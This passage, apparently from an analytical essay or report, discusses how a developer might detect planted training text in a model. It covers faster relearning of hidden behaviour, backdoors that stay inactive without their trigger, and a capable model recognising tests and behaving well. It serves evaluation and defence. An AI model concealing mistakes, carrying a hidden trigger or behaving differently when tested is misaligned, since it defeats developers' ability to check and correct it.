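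Learning speed might be a more sensitive measure, because Huang and colleagues found that models relearn hidden behaviour faster. If a suspect model learned to conceal mistakes from far fewer examples than a comparison model did, that would suggest it had learned something similar before. But the two models would have to be generally equally good at learning, which is difficult to arrange unless their training differs only in the suspect text.

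Deciding what to look for is the hardest part. OpenAI could choose two dangerous fields in advance, but planted text could encourage many different dispositions, and a backdoor would stay inactive unless a test included its trigger. A capable model might also recognise that it was being tested and behave well. A clean result would therefore be evidence only about the dispositions the developer tested for, and only if they appeared often enough to show up in the number of trials run.
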